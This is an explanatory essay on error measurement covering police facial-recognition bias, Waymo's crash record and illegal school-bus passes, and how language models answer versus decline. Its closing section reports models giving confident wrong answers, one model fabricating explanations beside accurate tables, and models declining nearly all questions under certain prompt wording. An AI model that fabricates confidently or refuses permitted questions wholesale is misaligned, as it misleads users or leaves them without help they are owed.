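Ratios between groups are even less certain. Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women, based on rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. But the standard error for White subjects equals their false positive rate, 0.04%, as it would if one person had produced every false match. If so, including a second White woman with as many false matches would have roughly halved the ratio.

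The absence of false positives at 0.9 calls for similar caution. Even if one Black woman in 20 had a face that produced false matches at that threshold, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including no such women.

The national database is also about 100 times the size of the laboratory's reference set, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every extra image carried the same independent risk of a false match, a false positive rate of 2.7% with 180,000 images would rise to about 94% with 19 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, because false matches are concentrated among certain faces and the national database has a different mix of people. Still, the laboratory's percentages are a poor guide to how often live searches return the wrong people.

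Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. The laboratory called a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. It made 12 comparisons in its main analysis, six for true positives and six for false positives. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

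A simple correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.42% here. The most important findings remain significant at that level: the ethnic differences in both rates and the gap in false positives between Black women and Black men. The overall difference in false positives between women and men does not, with a p-value of 2.5%, and the age difference narrowly misses the threshold at 0.5%. The National Physical Laboratory decided against a correction, partly because stricter tests are more likely to miss real differences.

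The risk of missing real differences deserves at least as much attention. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, a seven-point gap that fell just short of statistical significance in the uncorrected test (p = 0.051). Under one of the laboratory's definitions, a system is equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, so testing fewer people makes a system more likely to pass.

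### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police had some warning before 2024. The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups. Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the chiefs reversed the order in October.

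We can't tell from the fall from 56% to 14% how many good leads police lost, because both figures count lists that include the right person together with lists that don't. Suppose the higher threshold performed as 0.9 did in the laboratory, finding 91.9% of true matches and producing no false positives. Then the right person was in the database in only about 15% of searches (0.14 ÷ 0.919). At the lower threshold, those searches would account for about 15 of the 56 percentage points. The other 41 would be lists containing only the wrong people, and police would have lost almost no good leads by raising the threshold.

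The National Physical Laboratory's photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and CCTV stills are often much worse. Poor images lower the scores of true matches, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct identifications. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold for image quality. Rerunning a sample of past searches at both thresholds, using only those where police had confirmed the person's identity by other means, would show how many correct matches were lost. The published extracts from the documents give only the number of potential matches.

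Later figures suggest that the stricter setting is still not in use. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026. Of those, 74% returned at least one possible match.

Choosing a threshold partly means choosing who is harmed by the errors. A low threshold exposes more innocent people in the database to false matches, disproportionately Black women and Asian people. Raising it harms victims whose attackers police then fail to identify, and those failures are also uneven, since at 0.9 the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. Police chiefs could reasonably give great weight to solving serious crimes, but it is harder to defend accepting more false matches without knowing how many more correct identifications resulted, and without telling the regulator.

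The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had found out only the week before and called this "disappointing". She also asked the Home Office for urgent clarity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this to luck.

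### The officers who check the matches

The Home Office and the police reply that people make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer both examine a match before anyone acts on it, so a false match may take up only a few minutes of an operator's time, while a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. The Home Office says that these safeguards predate the laboratory's findings and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police have since reissued the training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

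This argument is serious because a false positive rate for software is not a rate of false accusations. But the laboratory did not test it, since its report puts officers' checks outside the scope of the evaluation. The Home Office cites training and procedure in its defence but gives no measurement of how often officers catch false matches. Reviewers' success at catching a machine's errors varies widely between tasks, and this task is hard because the software has picked out the most similar faces from millions. Officers' checks also leave the ratio of false matches between groups unchanged, unless officers are better at rejecting false candidates from some groups than from others.

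The lack of reported wrongful arrests is only weak reassurance. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, and CaraComp notes that police do not always log their searches, so some errors would be impossible to trace. A force could test how well its staff catch false matches by adding images of volunteers known not to be in the database to its searches, then counting how often operators and investigators wrongly confirm a match.

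At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined how the safeguards work in practice and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that the results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched.

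These findings undermine the assumption that every match gets the scrutiny the rules require, although they do not show how often the checks fail, and inspectors described the worst failures as few. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, said the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

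### Waiting for the replacement

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm from the company Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the software can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office left the operating settings to be chosen later and promised to monitor the software in use. By November 2026 it was making a stronger claim, describing the new algorithm in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) as proven to be "without bias". The earlier wording is more accurate, because a result at one threshold on one set of faces does not necessarily hold for others, and a difference too small for the test to detect may still exist.

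The replacement is also late. Officials had expected it to be operational in 2026, but in November the Home Office said that forces could start rolling it out from the following year. The Home Office also promised compulsory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. These measures are not yet law, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out only what the government intends to introduce.

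William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but listed the details it lacks. One question in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) is who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable. He expects the full details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

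## Waymo's robotaxis: few crashes and a repeated failure at school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes how many miles its driverless cars cover and how often they crash, and they crash much less often per mile than human drivers. But between the start of the 2025–26 school year and mid-January, its robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, 24 times. The crash rate doesn't include these violations because none caused a collision. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars make this error, because outsiders don't know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. The National Physical Laboratory could calculate how often face-search software returned the wrong people because it knew how many searches it had run.

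### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

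The 58 comes from a human benchmark. Waymo's researchers count crashes in police records and divide by official estimates of the miles people drove. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leave out freeways. They weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. The weighting matters because the benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

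The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Each has had one crash in 100 miles, but dividing one crash by their combined 200 miles would halve that rate. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is an estimate and would be about 510 without the correction.

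Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. However, the criteria for counting a crash as serious may favour Waymo. A Waymo crash counts only if the company's report to NHTSA alleges a serious injury or death and a police report confirms it, whereas a human driver's crash needs only the police report. If Waymo's method had missed three serious crashes, the reduction would be 90%, which is still very large.

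### Who has checked the figures

Scientific journals have published the benchmark method and two of Waymo's comparisons, which cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earlier one as finding an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The later one covers about a fifth of today's mileage. Waymo uses the same methods for its updates and releases the data so others can repeat the calculations.

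*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. By city, the overall rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to report it. Waymo's competitors don't report theirs. David Harkey, the institute's president, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

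According to Quartz, analysts point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo also can't adjust its human benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, as well as old cars. The car's age seems to explain little of the difference in safety. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for newer ones.

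The average also hides differences between types of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes, including those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How much a handful of crashes can prove

Serious crashes are so rare that only three occurred in 271 million miles. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians often use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3/*n*. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that the data still plausibly allow, which is about 3.0/*n* when *p* is small.

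The rule reproduces an estimate from the RAND Corporation. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by 275 million is also 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive enough miles. Waymo now drives 4 million miles a week, a rate at which 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

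If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for US drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4. So even that record would barely be enough to show that Waymo does no worse than human drivers on deaths.

Waymo's record includes a fatal crash if fault is ignored. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. If that is the only fatal crash, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.37 per 100 million miles. With one event, however, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the upper bound rises to 1.7, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or somewhat above it. The national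 figure is also a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatalities. With no further deaths, it would need about 430 million miles in total to bring the upper bound down to 1.1.

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. The count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% below the expected 58.

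Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. The 100% reduction in serious crashes that Waymo lists for Atlanta could easily be luck. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes there over 5.4 million miles, while Waymo had none. Average human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. By June the expected number had risen to 1.9, which still leaves a 15% chance of none.

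### Twenty-four passes in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* reports that NHTSA reasoned from this one incident and the distance the fleet was driving that the likelihood of similar earlier incidents was "high".

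Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles failing to stop, and by 20 November the school district had documented 19 passes by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car would sometimes stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and set off again while the stop arm was still out. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic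 citations to the flaw and reported no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software fix. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports the district's complaint that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five may have involved cars without the fix, because some cars did not receive the software until 17 November. But the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so at least five passes happened after every car had the fix.

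Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts the explanation. He argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. If so, a fix for cars that stop and then restart would not have corrected the failure to stop.

### Why the crash rate barely moves

A crash rate counts collisions, whether or not the car obeyed the law. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report on a Waymo that stopped for a school bus and was hit from behind. That incident counts as a crash, but the rate would have left out the violation if the Waymo had driven past the bus without hitting anything.

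Stopped school buses are also a tiny part of driving. If one of the 24 passes had killed a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

The passes also had a common cause, at least in part. Waymo's cars run the same software, so one faulty release gave thousands of them the same tendency to pass school buses at once, whereas human drivers who pass them each make a separate mistake. The miles driven on earlier releases could not have predicted this. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman objects on these grounds to any safety claim based on accumulated miles.

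That objection still holds for school buses, but it has weakened for crashes. Waymo had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025. It has driven more than 60% of its total miles since then, and serious crashes have stayed rare.

### The missing denominator

The failure rate at school buses is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times a Waymo met a bus showing its stop signals. Twenty-four passes would be a failure rate of 1% over 2,400 encounters, but 0.01% over 240,000. Nobody appears to have published the number of encounters. In the recall report, Waymo mentions "increased rates" of passing and says its safety board looked at rates for human drivers, but it gives neither rate.

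Without that number, people have used whatever denominators they could find, and the answer changes with each one.

| Comparison for Austin | Waymo | Human drivers | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all recorded violations | 24 of more than 7,000, or 0.3% | over 99% | Waymo hardly matters |
| Violations per vehicle | 24 for about 200 cars, or 12% | about 1% | Waymo is 12 times worse |
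| Violations per vehicle, adjusted for distance | 12% ÷ 5 = 2.4% | about 1% | Waymo is about twice as bad |

The 1% is Koopman's rough estimate, and he describes Waymo's record as perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. But robotaxis work all day. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles per vehicle. A private car that covers 13,000 miles a year averages 250 a week, about a fifth as far. Adjusting for distance removes most of the gap, but it doesn't account for how often either kind of driver meets a school bus.

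Koopman also argues that people learn from their tickets, because about 98% of Austin drivers who got one in the first semester did not get a second. This is weak evidence, since if only 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, roughly 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid another even if they had learned nothing.

Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers at school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This could be true, but nobody else can check it until Waymo publishes how often its cars and human drivers fail to stop, as a share of the times each encounters a stopped school bus. Waymo should be able to count its cars' encounters from their sensor data. To count human drivers' encounters, the district would need full video from a sample of bus stops, because the existing cameras photograph only the drivers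 who fail to stop.

After a fix, Waymo would need about 3,000 school bus encounters in a row without an illegal pass to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000 buses. In November 2026 the company said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

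### Measuring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean loss in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose two fleets have 100 cars each. In fleet A, every car causes $1,000 of harm a year. In fleet B, 95 cars cause none, four cause $5,000 each and one causes $80,000. Both fleets average $1,000 of harm per car. At the 5% level, conditional value at risk is the mean for the worst five cars, which is $1,000 for fleet A and (4 × $5,000 + $80,000) ÷ 5 = $20,000 for fleet B. An organisation could set a ceiling on this figure before it lets an AI agent work with less review.

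The measure depends heavily on a few cases. If the $80,000 accident didn't happen during a pilot, fleet B's conditional value at risk would be $4,000. Its average would be $200, so it would look five times safer than fleet A.

The measure would also fail to show the school-bus problem if Waymo calculated it from crash records, because passing a bus without a collision would count as zero loss. An evaluator would have to assign each pass an expected loss, the chance of hitting a child multiplied by the harm, even though nobody was hurt.

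### A wrong answer from Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo came upon a school bus picking up students in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who help the cars interpret unusual situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

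School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the finding, because the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Its preliminary report does not specify what the agent could see or how quickly they had to reply.

This was the reverse of automation bias, in which people defer to machines. The car had stopped correctly and requested help, and human oversight made the outcome worse. The agent's wrong "no" put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car moves off. If each agent wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so only 0.04% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if both were looking at the same poor image.

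The fix described in the recall could not have prevented this pass, because it addressed cars that started moving based on their own calculations. Some later passes may therefore also have had causes that the fix did not cover.

According to Waymo's safety page, an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The page does not give the number of agents, how many cars each one supports or how often their answers are wrong. The agents also handle emergencies. After a Waymo hit and slightly injured a student near a school in Santa Monica that January, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Staffing figures would help show whether agents have time to look properly, but the agents' error rate matters more. Waymo could measure it by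 sending agents recorded scenes for which it already knows the right answer.

### Whether to keep driving at school times

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, the company cited its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Koopman thinks a good average does not excuse breaking a clear safety law, and that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation.

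Waymo's position has some merit. In Austin its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25, so if passengers switched to average human drivers, every million miles of suspended service would add about 2.7 injury crashes. But Koopman also suggested alternatives to a full suspension, such as avoiding bus routes at the relevant times or putting safety drivers in the cars, and either would have kept much of the safety benefit.

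Federal investigators have not settled whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, having found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Austin's published figures suggest that most passes came before the fix was complete, since 19 of 24 were documented by 20 November 2025. Either NHTSA counted differently or it knows of many later passes that have not been made public.

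## Language models that answer when they should decline

At the school bus in Austin, the Waymo's software stopped the car and sent a question to a person. A language model can similarly decline to answer, but it often gives wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

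| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right (22 of 48) and o4-mini got 24% right (24 of 99).

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

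An accuracy score gives no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and declining has none, so a model tuned for accuracy scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

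Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison and then told both models always to guess. Without that instruction, the newer model, here called GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It answered an extra 62% of the questions, and about nine in ten of those extra answers were wrong, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, slightly less than the newer model, so its original lead came from its willingness to guess.

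### A penalty for wrong answers

The 2025 paper proposes a scoring rule that removes the incentive to guess. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question's instructions. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering raises the expected score when this is above zero. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold *t*.

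At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0, so the model should decline. It should still give an answer with a 95% chance of being right, which has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

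Applied to OpenAI's original figures, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

At either penalty, a program that declined every question would score higher than both models. The comparison is slightly unfair because neither model had information about a penalty.

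In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more often each time the threshold rose, but not often enough. All four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

The same study tested a simple remedy: the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

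*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule of this kind provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Evaluators have to test that ability separately.

### Calibration and its average error

When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

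ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Its stated confidence is 90% for 80 of them, and 60 of those (75%) are right. Its stated confidence is 55% for the other 20, and 11 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

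Evaluators commonly use ten bins of equal width. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that the result depends on the bins, partly because models often give round figures that fall on the edge of one. An average over bins can also hide a poorly calibrated bin. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a test on medical questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was right on only 41.1% of the answers to which it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. A doctor who trusted those probabilities would expect about one error in six answers but get more than one in two.

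A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not mean that a model rarely hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, and so has an ECE of zero.

### Confidence that cannot find the errors

Even a calibrated model's stated confidence may not help identify which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two hypothetical models each give 100 answers and get 80 right. Model A states the same confidence for every answer, while model B uses two confidence levels.

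| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| B | 96% | 72 | 3 |
| B | 32% | 8 | 17 |

Both models have an ECE of zero, because accuracy matches confidence in every row. But model A's 20 errors have the same confidence as its correct answers, while 17 of model B's 20 errors have low confidence.

AUROC, which the study of collapsed lungs used to compare X-ray scores, measures this difference. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). Every such pair of model A's answers is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B gives the higher confidence level to 90% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of pairs, and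 the two tie in 22%, so the AUROC is 0.765 + 0.11 = 0.875.

The difference matters once errors are penalised. At a threshold of 0.9, model A should decline everything and score 0. Model B should answer only the 75 questions on which it is 96% confident, scoring 72 − 3 × 9 = 45. An organisation could also use model B's confidence, but not model A's, to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer.

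Real models show the same split. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the confidence one model states in words with the probability it computes internally when given clear images. Their calibration plots look the same, but the AUROC is 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal probability. The rheumatology study found the opposite problem in Microsoft-Decision-1, which was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but had an AUROC of 0.811. Overconfidence is easier to fix because engineers can scale down every confidence figure without changing their order, whereas scaling cannot help when the order is uninformative.

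### Current models on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so a model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

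Scores have since risen a lot. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The model got 79% of questions right, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29. The model might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, but its score is not evidence that it is ready for work in which one error cancels out nine right answers.

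Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains how Gemini 3 Flash could have a rate of 91% and the highest accuracy of any model tested. Calculated the same way, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 33% (26 of 78) and o4-mini's was 99% (75 of 76).

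Used alone, the rate rewards declining as strongly as accuracy rewards guessing, and a program that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. In an earlier snapshot by Artificial Analysis, an even smaller model led with 1%. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply a rate of about 57%, yet it answers far more questions correctly than incorrectly.

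### False confidence in products

Benchmarks like these test isolated questions, whereas many companies now use models as agents that search through documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 financial questions, three times each, with a folder of documents to search. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the share of questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro freely gave a wrong answer rose from 14.8% to 32.5%. The models also had to state their confidence, which Sánchez reports was the same whether they were right or wrong.

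In a simpler test, models read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 97.8%. A buyer who compared only their stated confidence would have thought them about equally reliable.

Sánchez also documents a case from real use in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of numbers alongside fabricated explanations. One case cannot show how often this happens. The wider study is also limited because it comes from a single author at a company, and an audit of its grading software found that several conclusions depended on how the software marked answers.

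In a larger test of AI assistants that the public already uses, the European Broadcasting Union found that they misrepresented news in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi. That figure doesn't measure how sure the assistants sounded. In a pilot, staff could record the system's confidence in each answer, grade a random sample, and report what share of the answers above 90% confidence were wrong.

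### Declining too much

Penalties for wrong answers may simply produce models that refuse to help. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share declined by less than one percentage point, so the rate depended on the wording and hardly at all on the penalty.

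The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked them to give that answer or abstain. They still barely responded to the threshold. The larger models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did respond, so Moon's result may not apply to them. But it does show that declining often is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

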